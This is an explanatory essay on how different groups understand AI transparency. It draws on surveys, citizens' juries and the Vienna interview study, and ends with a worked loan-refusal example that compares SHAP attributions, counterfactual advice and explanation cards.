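Few people would think to ask whether AI was used in a decision about their benefits or loan. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024. Only 18% had heard that AI can assess who qualifies for welfare benefits, and 24% that it can assess whether someone will repay a loan, while 93% had heard of driverless cars.

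*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments, each with 200 people, based on real bail cases from Florida. Participants expected both AI and human decision-makers to justify their decisions, and blamed them to a similar degree when things went wrong. But a program can't pay compensation or reopen a case, so anyone asking who is responsible needs the name of a person or an office.

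The last question can mean two things. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes contesting a decision the person believes is wrong from recourse, where the person accepts the decision as correct but wants a different one. A job-seeker correctly recorded as out of work for 14 months may want to know what would raise her score. One who was working abroad during that time wants the office to correct its records.

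According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), the information people need to contest a decision could be how uncertain the model was about their case, rather than a description of its internal logic. If the job-seeker's score was just below the cut-off and the program is often wrong about people like her, she could argue that her counsellor should not have relied on the score.

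### What 24 people asked in Vienna

Explanations of AI usually start from what an expert thinks other people should know. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) let people with little knowledge of AI ask the questions instead. They interviewed 24 people, recruited mostly through a job agency and at an apartment complex with many retired residents. Nine were job counsellors, care workers or doctors, who might use AI systems in their work. Most of the others were job-seekers or retired people, whom the systems would affect.

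Each participant considered one of two systems. The first, the AMS algorithm, predicts a job-seeker's chances of employment from features such as age, education and nationality. Austria's public employment agency wanted it to help counsellors decide what support to offer, but never put it into use and suspended the project in 2021 after privacy objections. The second is a wristband for older people that raises an alarm when they fall and records how they sleep, move and eat.

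Participants read a short description and learned that they would vote on whether to introduce the system. They then had 15 minutes to ask anything they liked, and a researcher answered aloud from prepared information. For another 15 minutes they could also consult a list of questions that earlier researchers had collected from AI practitioners. Before the questions and again after the vote, they rated their understanding, their confidence in their decision, and the system's risks and benefits. The wristband won 11 of 12 votes. The employment algorithm lost six to five, with one abstention.

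The researchers sorted the questions into four categories and published them as a "question bank" for people who design explanations for non-experts.

| Category | What people asked about | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| System context | Why an institution wants the system, who is responsible and what will follow | "What is the benefit for society?" | 69 |
| System usage | How people and organisations would use it in practice | "What are the options for correction?" | 89 |
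| Data | What data the system learned from, and whether the data are correct and safe | "What is the sample size of the training data?" | 43 |
| System specifications | Features, outputs, errors and limits | "How does the wristband work?" | 187 |

These totals don't show what mattered most to people, because they asked many of the questions about data and specifications only after seeing the practitioners' list. The questions they added to that list are more informative, and include all the types of question about context and usage, such as why the institution wants the system and how it would affect the relationship between counsellor and job-seeker.

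Participants who saw high risks tended to ask about the intentions behind a system, while those who saw low risks asked how it operated. But this contrast largely reflects differences between the two systems. People generally saw the wristband as low-risk, and it accounted for 30 of the 31 questions about operating a system, including whether you can shower with it, which doesn't apply to an employment score. Participants also tended to be critical of the job agency, which may have made them curious about its motives. So the study can't show that a sense of risk by itself changes what people ask.

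One fact could be enough to shift someone's concern from what the algorithm considered to whether it was fair. A job counsellor asked what the algorithm meant by "regional labor market" and learned that this feature also stood in for the job-seeker's place of residence. "I find that quite discriminatory, I have to say," the counsellor replied.

After half an hour of answers, nine participants felt more confident in their vote, but only four felt they understood the system better, and six felt they understood it less. One said, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." A lower rating of one's own understanding can therefore be a sign of learning. A high rating may not mean much, since one retired participant explained theirs by mentioning late-night television programmes about AI. Someone who has learned the one thing that mattered to them may also reasonably feel more confident.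 But the researchers didn't test anyone's factual knowledge, so the study can't show whose confidence was justified.

The participants were deciding whether to introduce a system, and none of them had just been refused by one. Only six of their questions were about how a system would handle a particular case, but a rejected applicant would probably ask almost entirely about their own case.

### When people would give up an explanation

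People may want an explanation less if it makes the decision less accurate. *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes two citizens' juries that considered the choice between explanation and accuracy. The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, were preparing guidance on explaining AI decisions. The ICO commissioned the juries jointly with a research centre for patient safety.

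*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the votes of two 18-member juries that met in Coventry and Manchester in February 2019. The members of each jury were chosen to resemble the population of England. Over five days, they heard experts argue for accuracy and for explanations, then chose between three imaginary systems in four settings.

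| Setting | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job candidates | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors wanted a quick and correct result and thought patients could do little with the reasons for it. One compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". In recruitment and criminal justice, jurors thought people could use an explanation to challenge the decision, improve their chances next time or check for bias. Most jurors also thought explanations mattered less where they wouldn't expect one from a human, and none thought that every AI decision needs one.

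The jurors had to accept a trade-off between accuracy and explanation that some experts consider artificial, because a highly accurate system may also be explainable. The ICO acknowledges that the questions may have led jurors to think of the majority who get a correct result. Some of the industry representatives who discussed the findings in March 2019 doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined receiving a wrong diagnosis. The recruitment result is less certain than the medical ones, because 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle system while the Manchester jurors split evenly between all three.

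Later surveys seem to disagree. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that 62% of people in the UK think AI decisions should always come with an explanation, and only 8% think accuracy matters more. The 62% appears to include the 37% who want humans to make the decisions and explain them. But *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that people put accuracy first when they had to trade it against interpretability.

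The way the researchers asked may explain much of this. The 2022 participants used a slider to weigh accuracy against explanation for particular applications, after reading that more of one often means less of the other. The UK survey asked about automated decisions in general, so some people may have pictured a benefits office and others a hospital. The juries' responses suggest that people give different answers for these settings.

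In the UK survey, 65% of respondents said a procedure for appealing against AI decisions would make them more comfortable with AI, and 61% said the same of information about how AI had made decisions about them. An office that offers only the information would leave out the slightly more popular option.

### How more information can fail people

An office can disclose a great deal without helping anyone. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) uses the transparency scholar David Heald's distinction between nominal and effective transparency. Transparency is nominal if the audience can't understand or use the information an organisation publishes, and effective if they can. An organisation can also hide an awkward fact, deliberately or by accident, by releasing so much material that nobody can find it. If the employment office sent the job-seeker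 60 pages on its program, she might miss the line about her 14 months without work.

Some industry representatives told the ICO that people should be able to choose how much detail they get. The employment office could put the main reason in its letter and offer the rest on request. This would reduce overload, but the job-seeker would have to know there was something worth requesting. Several people in Vienna sensed they were missing something but couldn't say what.

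An explanation can also leave people thinking they understand more than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Schmude and colleagues cite a survey by Bertrand and colleagues on a financial robo-adviser, in which explanations from SHAP, a popular technical method, did not improve users' understanding or help them judge how far to trust the advice.

Disclosing the use of AI can also reduce trust. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments that compared people who disclosed their use of AI with people who didn't, on tasks ranging from communication and analysis to art.

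*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Trust fell by 16% among students whose professor used AI for grading, by 18% among investors who saw that a firm had used it in an advertisement, and by 20% among clients of graphic designers. Gentler wording, such as a note that a human had reviewed the output, did not remove the effect. Trust fell even further when someone else exposed the use of AI.

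Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to reduced legitimacy, meaning a weaker sense that someone is doing a job in the proper way. Their 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, links it to three more specific impressions: that the person works in an unusual way, is less committed to the job, and produces work that is less authentically their own.

These experiments mainly tested people who admit using AI in their own work, and some organisations, such as investment funds. They did not test benefits offices or lenders that use AI to make decisions about the public. The grading professor is the closest case, but few people expect a benefits letter to express its author's authentic self, and a claimant can't take her claim to a competing office. The effect could be weaker in such cases, or stronger where people already distrust the institution.

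Even outside public offices, disclosure doesn't always lower trust. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) describes similar losses of trust for news but mixed results for advertising, all in American, Dutch and British samples. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites a study of research abstracts where disclosure stopped readers speculating about who had written the text and made it seem more trustworthy.

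The amount of detail in a disclosure may also affect trust. Prajod (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, showed 40 people news articles with no disclosure, a single line about AI, or a detailed account. Only the detailed account lowered trust, although about two-thirds of participants said they preferred it. Both kinds of disclosure made readers check sources more often.

Lower trust is therefore not always a failure. If the employment program makes mistakes, a suspicious job-seeker who checks her dates is better off than a trusting one. An office that hid the program to protect its reputation would take away her reason to check. The experiments also suggest the office would lose more trust if a journalist revealed the program than if it disclosed the program itself.

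### Leaving transparency to the experts

These difficulties support the objection that there is little point in giving lay people transparency because they can't use it. The usual reply is that others can use it for them. Heald writes that an organisation's openness achieves little without outside "receptors" able to process the information. Journalists, lawyers and advocacy groups can do this, as Civio did when it obtained the code of Spain's BOSCO program.

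The American news organisation ProPublica did something similar with COMPAS. It published data on more than 7,000 defendants whom the program had scored in one Florida county. Researchers have since used the data to study the program's fairness, and Lima and colleagues took their bail cases from it. A defendant who saw only their own score could not have found a pattern across thousands of people.

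Affected people can also act as their own intermediaries. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, where workers had no way to share information about the clients who posted the jobs. Two researchers, Irani and Silberman, set up Turkopticon, where workers could warn one another about bad clients without needing to understand Amazon's software.

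This is a good reply for faults that affect many people, but a weaker one for a single refusal, because few journalists or lawyers will take up a case about one training course. People can also depend too much on a helper. Some participants in Vienna wanted to know how the researcher would vote, and relying on that answer would have meant skipping the explanation. Schmude and colleagues recommend working with civil society organisations that already advise people on money and legal problems, but did not test how well this works.

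Lay people are also more capable than the objection implies. The jurors gave sensible reasons for wanting an explanation in one setting and not in another, though they had five days and a series of experts to help them. One participant in the ICO's industry discussions evidently thought people could use their rights without that much help. The participant warned that if the public knew more about its rights, more people might exercise them, and some organisations might not want the extra work.

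Intermediaries also depend on the people they help. A lawyer or advice centre can study the employment program's documentation, but somebody has to bring them the case, and a job-seeker who doesn't know about the program has no reason to. They may also need facts only the job-seeker can supply, such as where she was working during the 14 months the program counted as a gap.

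## How far the groups differ when asked the same questions

Most of the evidence that people read transparency differently comes from studies of one group at a time. Researchers asked engineers about faulty software agents, judges about bail recommendations and job-seekers about an employment score. Because each group was asked different questions, some of the differences in their answers may come from the tasks rather than the people. A fairer test is to ask several groups the same questions.

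Smith and colleagues asked three groups the same questions about generative AI in an online survey that ran from October 2025 to April 2026. They compared 250 end-users, 94 builders (developers and members of product teams) and 56 policymakers (people who work in AI regulation or advise on it). The respondents lived in 27 countries, though about two-thirds were in the United States or South Africa.

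The researchers recruited 290 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 110 through their own professional networks. Most of the policymakers came through these networks. The builders came mainly from Prolific according to the paper's main text, but mainly from personal contacts according to an appendix. People who know researchers in this field may have thought about transparency more than the average developer or official, so the professionals in the sample could be unusually well informed.

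### Shared goals

End-users, builders and policymakers all most often chose accuracy and privacy when asked which two things matter most to them in a generative AI tool. When asked to choose up to two goals for transparency itself, all three groups put protecting privacy and sensitive information in their top two. End-users and policymakers also put safety and reliability in their top two, while builders put fairness.

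End-users were still more likely than the other groups to choose accuracy, and builders were more likely than end-users to want to understand how a tool works. About one in three policymakers prioritized knowing whether AI had produced something, compared with 13–15% of the other two groups. Article 50 and California's AI Transparency Act mainly require this kind of disclosure.

Respondents then rated 13 transparency features from 1 (not at all important) to 5. Six were things people might see while using a tool, such as source citations, plain-language explanations and confidence indicators. The other seven concerned oversight of the system, such as independent audits, information about training data and ways to seek redress. Every group rated every feature highly, with averages between 3.97 and 4.75.

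End-users rated citations higher than the professionals did, while policymakers gave higher ratings to audits, training data information and reports on social impact. Everyone considered these features important, and the groups differed only in how important they found them. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, because the researchers tested 13 features without correcting for multiple comparisons.

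In a focus group with 20 end-users, participants linked these features to practical worries. They wanted sources so they could check whether an answer was accurate. When discussing privacy, one participant asked about the companies behind the tools, "Who is going to hold them responsible?" A policymaker could easily have asked the same question. Designers of explanations for lay people often concentrate on the output on the screen, but this participant was also asking about the companies' accountability.

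### The gap score

The groups differed much more on which features they thought their tools provided. Respondents said whether the generative AI tool they had used last, or one they used regularly, provided each feature. Smith and colleagues calculated what they call a gap by converting the feature's average importance rating to a scale from 0 to 100, then subtracting the percentage of respondents who said it was available.

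Among end-users who answered yes or no, 66% said their tool provided information about privacy. The gap between importance and availability was 25 points, so the importance score must have been about 91. (An average rating of 4.64 gives 91 if 1 counts as 0 and 5 as 100.) Among builders, 80% said the information was available and the gap was 7 points, which implies an importance score of about 87. The two gaps differ by 18 points, of which 14 come from availability and 4 from importance.

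The averages across all 13 features follow the same pattern.

| Measure | End-users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average importance (0–100) | 81.9 | 83.7 | 83.2 |
| Average availability | 46.9% | 65.1% | 60.2% |
| Average gap in the paper's text | 35 | 17 | 22 |
| Average gap in a figure note | 35.6 | 19.4 | 23.0 |
| Say current practice reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
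| Know of or have used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |

The paper gives two slightly different sets of average gaps and doesn't explain the difference. The researchers may have averaged over features in one set and over people in the other. The order of the groups is the same in both, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

The subtraction is a bigger problem because it compares the strength of an opinion with a share of people. Suppose everyone rates a feature 4 out of 5, which gives an importance score of 75, and 75% have it. The gap is zero, although a quarter of them lack something they consider important. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that combining the two measures makes the size of a gap hard to interpret. The gap is more useful for comparing groups on the same feature, since it is calculated the same way for each.

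Availability also reflects only what people perceive. Companies usually publish privacy information in policies and settings, so many of the end-users who said their tool had none may have missed it. The groups may have had different tools in mind too. The score leaves out anyone who answered "I don't know", which was 121 of the 400 respondents for independent audits and 10 to 35 for the features people meet while using a tool. People who don't know whether a chatbot has been audited are not well informed about it, but their answers don't widen the gap.

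The question about how well current practice reflects people's needs involves no subtraction and gives a similar result. 28% of end-users answered "very well", compared with about half of builders and policymakers. People with larger gaps also tended to say their needs were less well met. These results are good evidence that end-users are less satisfied than the other groups with the transparency they get, even if the size of the difference in points means little.

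### Why builders and policymakers find more

The difference arises partly because end-users are less likely than builders to find system cards, which describe a whole AI product and often its safety tests, or to get much from them. End-users considered public documentation important, but only 29% had heard of or used system cards, and 32% model cards. Among those who knew of system cards, end-users rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100 and builders at 80.

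Smith and colleagues link this pattern to builders' greater influence over which transparency features companies develop. The survey results are consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it, because the survey didn't cover how companies decide what to build. Builders might also report more features because they know where to look. Both explanations can be true, since companies that write their documents for engineers tend to put them where engineers look.

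Policymakers knew almost as much about system cards as builders did and were almost as likely to say their needs were met very well, which is some evidence against the idea that transparency mainly serves builders. The divide is clearer between people whose jobs involve AI and people who just use it. However, the policymakers were recruited through researchers' contacts, so they may know the documents better than most policymakers do.

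Builders also lack some of the information they want, despite their influence. The gap for confidence indicators, which would estimate how likely a system's answer is to be right, was 55 points for end-users, 29 for builders and 30 for policymakers. All three groups also reported large gaps for training data information and for system prompts, the standing instructions that guide a tool's responses. Shortages that affect every group probably need a different remedy from those that affect only end-users.

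Smith and colleagues suggest three reasons why a group may report that a feature is missing: its members have no access to it, can't find it, or have seen it but don't consider it good enough. A company would need to know which reason applies before deciding whether to build something new, move a link or rewrite a page.

### How a change of task changes the answers

The survey also asked respondents to consider two imaginary situations. In the first, they imagined asking a chatbot where the Magnetic North Pole is and chose the three kinds of transparency that would be most useful. All three groups mostly chose the chatbot's sources, its level of confidence and an explanation of how it had reached its answer. The professional differences nearly disappeared, although end-users chose sources more often (72%) than policymakers (55%) or builders (48%).

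The second situation depended on the respondent's role. End-users asked a chatbot about a headache that had lasted more than four hours, and the share who wanted a statement of what the system should and shouldn't be used for rose from 12% to 44%. Builders had to choose an AI model for a customer service chatbot, and the share who picked at least one feature related to oversight, such as audits or information about training data, rose from 56% to 77%.

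Policymakers asked a chatbot about current transparency standards while preparing a briefing on new rules. Their choices were close to those in the first situation, except that they favoured sources more and explanations less. Smith and colleagues think this is because they were still checking a chatbot's answer, not making a regulatory decision. If so, what people want from transparency depends partly on what they are doing at the time, and regulators who ask a chatbot a question want much the same as anyone else who does.

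The wording may explain some of the change among end-users. In the North Pole question, the statement of limits was that the system was for "educational study support". In the headache question, it was an instruction not to use the system for diagnosis and to consult a medical professional, which is more useful. Each group also saw only its own second situation, so the survey can't show whether end-users would care more about audits if they had to choose a model.

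Very few end-users, only 8% even in the headache question, chose a way to challenge or report the answer. A person with a headache can ignore the chatbot or call a doctor, but a person whose benefits claim has failed needs someone to reconsider it, so the low figure doesn't mean that people care little about contestability. An appeals procedure was popular in the Ada Lovelace Institute's UK survey, which did ask about AI decisions.

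The importance people gave privacy also depended on what they were asked. Privacy was a leading goal for transparency in general, but only 11% of end-users put privacy information among the three most useful features for the headache question. A company that asked people only about their principles would design a different screen from one that asked what would help them with a particular answer.

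### Two surveys from 2022

Earlier surveys, done before most people had used a chatbot, asked about AI principles more broadly. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) compared a representative sample of the US public (516 people) with 140 AI practitioners and 607 crowdworkers, who do small online jobs such as labelling data. These counts exclude inattentive respondents.

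Each person chose the five values they considered most important from a list of 12. Among the public, 76% chose safety, and over 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose fairness, inclusiveness and dignity more often than the public did. When rating particular uses of AI, practitioners gave most values, including transparency, lower scores than the public did.

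Part of the disagreement comes from the kind of people who become practitioners. In this sample, 52% of practitioners described themselves as liberal, compared with 26% of the public, and Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this political difference explains about 27% of the difference over fairness. They recruited most practitioners through Twitter, so the political difference may partly reflect who saw the invitation.

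The type of system affected people's ratings of transparency even more than their group did. Jakesch and colleagues asked about AI that predicts disease, assesses loans, selects advertisements or recommends films. In their statistical model, changing the system from loans to films lowered the rated importance of transparency nearly twice as much as changing the respondent from a member of the public to a practitioner. This supports the later finding that people's priorities depend on the situation. All the groups preferred safety to transparency when developers could improve safety only by keeping the system's decision process opaque.

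In both surveys, the public cared strongly about privacy and reliable results, and people who build AI placed fairness higher than others did. The results differ on whether builders consider transparency less important. In the 2026 survey, builders' average importance score for transparency was slightly higher than that of end-users. This difference may come from the questions, since the 2026 respondents rated features of generative AI tools, while the earlier practitioners rated abstract values for systems such as a bank's loan software. Attitudes may also have changed. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies and found that practitioners had become more aware of responsible AI since the early studies.

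The other 2022 survey, by Khan, Akbar and colleagues in *AI Ethics*, covered 99 AI practitioners and "lawmakers" (a group that included lawyers) in 20 countries. Both groups ranked transparency first out of 21 principles. Their full rankings had a correlation of 0.819, where 1 would mean an identical order, though the lawmakers ranked fairness fifth and the practitioners ranked it seventh.

This finding agrees with the similar importance ratings from builders and policymakers in 2026, but the evidence for it is weaker. Khan and colleagues recruited respondents through industry contacts, law forums and social media. Their comparison of the groups lists only 29 lawmakers and 52 practitioners, which leaves 18 of the 99 respondents unaccounted for. Their ranking of fairness also conflicts with the results of Jakesch and colleagues, whose practitioners ranked it highly.

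Deng and colleagues compared four surveys of practitioners' priorities, including these two. The other two, from 2024 and 2025, ranked fairness and transparency below principles such as safety and reliability. Deng and colleagues suggest that the results conflict because the surveys differed in their samples and settings, so any single ranking is a poor guide to what developers in general value.

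Larger surveys suggest that experts and the public can share specific worries about AI while differing widely on whether they expect to benefit from it. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 experts who had written or presented papers at AI conferences. In each group, 55% were highly concerned about biased decisions, and 55% of the public and 57% of experts wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. But 76% of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public.

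*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared the views of 1,110 members of the public with those of 119 academic experts. The two groups had similar views of AI that makes medical diagnoses, but differed over AI that decides legal cases. Experts generally saw less risk and more benefit, and gave risk less weight in their overall judgement. Neither survey measured what people want from transparency, but someone who expects to benefit from a system may be content with less information about it.

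### Agreeing on the word

People can rank a principle equally highly and still mean different things by it. Khan and colleagues, whose survey shows the strongest agreement on the importance of transparency, also asked how much various problems would damage each principle. For transparency, 77% of respondents said that differing interpretations of principles would have a major or catastrophic effect. Khan and colleagues suggest that practitioners may see transparency in more technical terms than lawyers and policymakers, but their questions didn't test this.

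Wording affected their ranking too. Both groups put transparency at the top of the list and explainability at the bottom, although many guidelines treat explainability as part of transparency. Most respondents still supported explainability, but a company that read only the ranking could conclude that nobody cares much about explanations.

Jakesch and colleagues reduced this problem by giving everyone the same definition, under which a transparent system "produces decisions that people can understand". They placed appeals under accountability, so a respondent who mainly wanted to challenge a loan refusal had a reason to choose accountability instead. A shared definition makes the rankings easier to compare, but it also removes the differences in interpretation that a study of how groups read the principle would need to find. Jakesch and colleagues say they did not explore how groups interpret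 the values. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), a qualitative study of people who work on AI agents, similarly points out that the survey format revealed little about how people reason.

The 2026 survey has a milder version of this limitation. Smith and colleagues found broad agreement on the purpose of transparency and on which features matter. But they mostly asked respondents what they wanted for themselves, so the survey provides little evidence about whom else the groups think transparency should serve. They also did not ask what would count as proof.

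Suppose a builder and an end-user both rate source citations 5 out of 5 for importance, and their chatbot gives links to three long reports. The builder may say that the chatbot provides sources, while the end-user, who can't find the relevant sentence in any of the reports, may say that it doesn't. The survey would show that they agree on how important citations are and differ on whether the chatbot provides them, but their disagreement is about what a source has to do. Some of the gap between end-users and builders could therefore come from reading "source citations" differently.

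People in the same job can also differ in this way, and an average for the group hides their disagreement. Some of the builders Naik and colleagues interviewed mainly wanted to see a system's inner workings, but another pointed out that companies introduce a product by listing "all the things that it can do" and very rarely list what it can't.

The case for shared goals is also limited to the people surveyed. None of these surveys included judges as a group. The end-users in the 2026 survey had chosen to use generative AI and could ignore a bad answer, which an applicant can't do with a refusal. The loan scenario used by Jakesch and colleagues comes closer to an applicant's position, because respondents imagined a bank whose software automatically rejects thousands of applications. But they judged the system as outsiders, and none of them had to decide what to do about a rejection of their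 own.

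## One loan refusal tested against four readings

An invented case can show what happens when people with different readings of transparency judge the same explanation. Suppose a woman applies to her bank for a loan. The bank uses scoring software from an outside firm, which calculates each applicant's score from four facts:

Score = 0.02 × yearly income (in thousands of euros) + 0.05 × account balance (in thousands of euros) + 0.01 × months at the current address − 0.30 if the postcode has a flag

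The firm flags postcodes where many borrowers are in arrears. The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 0.70. The applicant earns €30,000, has €4,000 in her account, moved in eight months ago and lives in a flagged postcode. Her score is 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.08 − 0.30 = 0.58, so the bank refuses her. Its letter advises her to increase her account balance by €2,400 and apply again.

Real credit models usually have more features and often aren't simple sums. But anyone can check this one with a calculator, so the problems that follow don't come from the model's complexity.

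### Two correct explanations

The software firm can use SHAP to calculate how much each of the four facts contributes to the gap between her score and the average. The average applicant earns €35,000, has €6,000 in the account and has lived at the same address for 20 months. One applicant in five lives in a flagged postcode, so the flag's average value is 0.2. These values give an average score of 0.70 + 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.06 = 1.14, which is 0.56 above hers.

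For a model that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average value, provided the features are independent of one another. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) gives this formula, and *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) includes a proof. The main step is that learning the applicant's income changes her expected score by 0.02 × (30 − 35) = −0.10, whether or not one already knows her balance or postcode. The order in which SHAP counts the features therefore makes no difference, unlike in the earlier house price example.

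| Feature | Applicant | Average | Calculation | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousand euros) | 30 | 35 | 0.02 × (30 − 35) | −0.10 |
| Balance (thousand euros) | 4 | 6 | 0.05 × (4 − 6) | −0.10 |
| Months at address | 8 | 20 | 0.01 × (8 − 20) | −0.12 |
| Flagged postcode | 1 | 0.2 | −0.30 × (1 − 0.2) | −0.24 |
| Total | | | | −0.56 |

The postcode is the largest factor and accounts for 43% of the difference. Its value is −0.24, although the flag takes 0.30 off her score, because the average score already includes a fifth of that deduction. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that the average of a yes-or-no feature generally has no natural interpretation, so figures like this one are hard to explain to a customer.

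The bank's letter uses a counterfactual explanation instead. The applicant is 0.12 short of the threshold, and each extra €1,000 in her account adds 0.05, so she needs another €2,400. This would bring her score to 0.60 + 0.32 + 0.08 − 0.30 = 0.70, which is the threshold.

Both explanations are correct, but the letter never mentions the postcode. The bank could have given other correct counterfactuals. She would also qualify with €6,000 more income, with another 12 months at her address, or without the flag, which would give her a score of 0.88.

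American lenders must explain refusals in a way closer to the SHAP table. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) compares counterfactuals with the notices that US credit laws require, which normally list up to four main reasons. One officially suggested method for choosing these reasons is to find where an applicant's points fall furthest below the average for all applicants. For this model, that method gives the same four figures as SHAP, so the postcode would come first.

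However, a lender doesn't have to explain how a reason counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. An applicant might learn from such a notice what hurt her score most, but not how to improve it. The customer in the invented case gets a precise target but doesn't learn that her address mattered.

### When the applicant follows the advice

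She saves €200 a month and has the extra €2,400 after a year. She then moves to a cheaper flat in the same postcode and applies again. Her months at the current address have gone back to zero, so her score is 0.60 + 0.32 + 0 − 0.30 = 0.62, and the bank refuses her a second time.

The model hadn't changed and the calculation contained no mistake, but the figure of €2,400 was correct only if everything else stayed the same, a condition missing from the letter. She moved, so €2,400 was too little. If she had stayed in her old flat, she could have qualified after six months with half that amount, because by then she would have gained 0.06 from the extra €1,200 and 0.06 from the extra time at her address.

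Barocas and colleagues give a similar example about employment. Someone told by a lender to earn more may move to a better-paid job, but this resets their length of employment, which can count against them. Someone who waits for a raise improves both their income and their length of employment, and may need a smaller increase than the lender suggested. A lender would have to know a good deal about a person's life to give advice that suits it. The bank could have warned this applicant about moving if it had asked about her plans, but she might reasonably consider those none of its business.

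Advice can also go out of date. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, simulated people following such recommendations while conditions changed. They found that the recommendations became less reliable as the trend in those conditions grew stronger, even when they came from methods designed to be robust.

Competition causes a further problem when a lender can make only a limited number of loans. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) describes how people who make the suggested changes, often with considerable effort or expense, can still lose to one another or to stronger new applicants. If the bank sent the same letter to everyone it refused, those who saved the most would raise the standard for the rest.

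### Four verdicts on the same refusal

Suppose the software firm keeps the SHAP table, the bank has the firm's instructions for use, and the applicant has only the letter.

| Reading | What it asks in this case | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Is the method correct, and can a colleague reproduce the result? | **Pass** | The SHAP values add up to the difference in scores, and €2,400 reverses the decision if nothing else changes. |
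| Regulators | Does the bank hold the required instructions for use? | **Pass** | The firm supplied them, with the system's accuracy, its limits and the meaning of the score. |
| Judges | Which data did the bank use, how did it use them, and what would change the result? | **Fail** | The letter answers only the last question, and leaves out an important condition. |
| Affected people | Was it my address, and can I appeal? | **Fail** | The letter doesn't answer either question. |

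The developers' pass would be less secure with a more complicated model, because different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same result. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 14 of 19 practitioners said they came across such conflicts in their daily work. Their reasons for choosing one method over another included how easy it was to implement and how recently it was published, which may be sensible considerations for a busy engineer but have little to do with the applicant.

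The refusal passes the regulators' reading because of the documents that Article 13 of the AI Act will require, which go to the bank. An inspector who applied Article 86 strictly could easily fail it, since a savings target hardly covers the main elements of the decision.

The bank could do much better in court with information that it or the software firm already has. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires a company to explain intelligibly how it actually used someone's data. The bank could write, "We used your income, balance, time at your address and postcode. Your postcode took 0.30 off your score, and you were 0.12 short." It wouldn't have to develop a new method or reveal the rest of the formula.

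The answer to her other question should be yes if she lives in the European Union. Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive, reproduced by Lawplayer, gives consumers the right to human intervention, including a clear explanation of the assessment, when a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data. According to Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II*, they can also express their point of view and request a review of the decision, and they are entitled to be told about these rights. The rules apply from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023). A review doesn't guarantee a different result, but the letter should have mentioned that she could request one.

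### Explanation cards

The failed advice shows that a correct explanation may need a statement of when it holds. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, propose supplying one with each explanation. Their "explanation card" tells the reader in plain language which conclusions they can and can't draw. For loan advice, it covers three things that applicants tend to take for granted:

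- **Monotonicity** means that doing more than the advice requires won't hurt. If €2,400 is enough, €3,000 should be enough too.
- **Stability of the counterfactual** means that the advice still works if the applicant's other circumstances change within stated limits.
- **Stability around the input** means that similar applicants also get a refusal and can reverse it by making the same change.

The provider checks the second property by looking for a range of values for each feature around the suggested target. Everyone whose values fall within all of these ranges must get the loan. It checks the third by looking for ranges around the applicant's present values. Everyone within all of those ranges must be refused now but qualify after making the suggested change.

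Günther and colleagues use a model trained on German credit data to show why these checks are necessary. Their example card advises an applicant without savings to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. It adds that the advice holds only as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Another card, for a model that predicts income, suggests a master's degree and a 32-hour week, but the guarantee ends if the person goes on to a higher degree. Few people would guess either condition from the advice alone.

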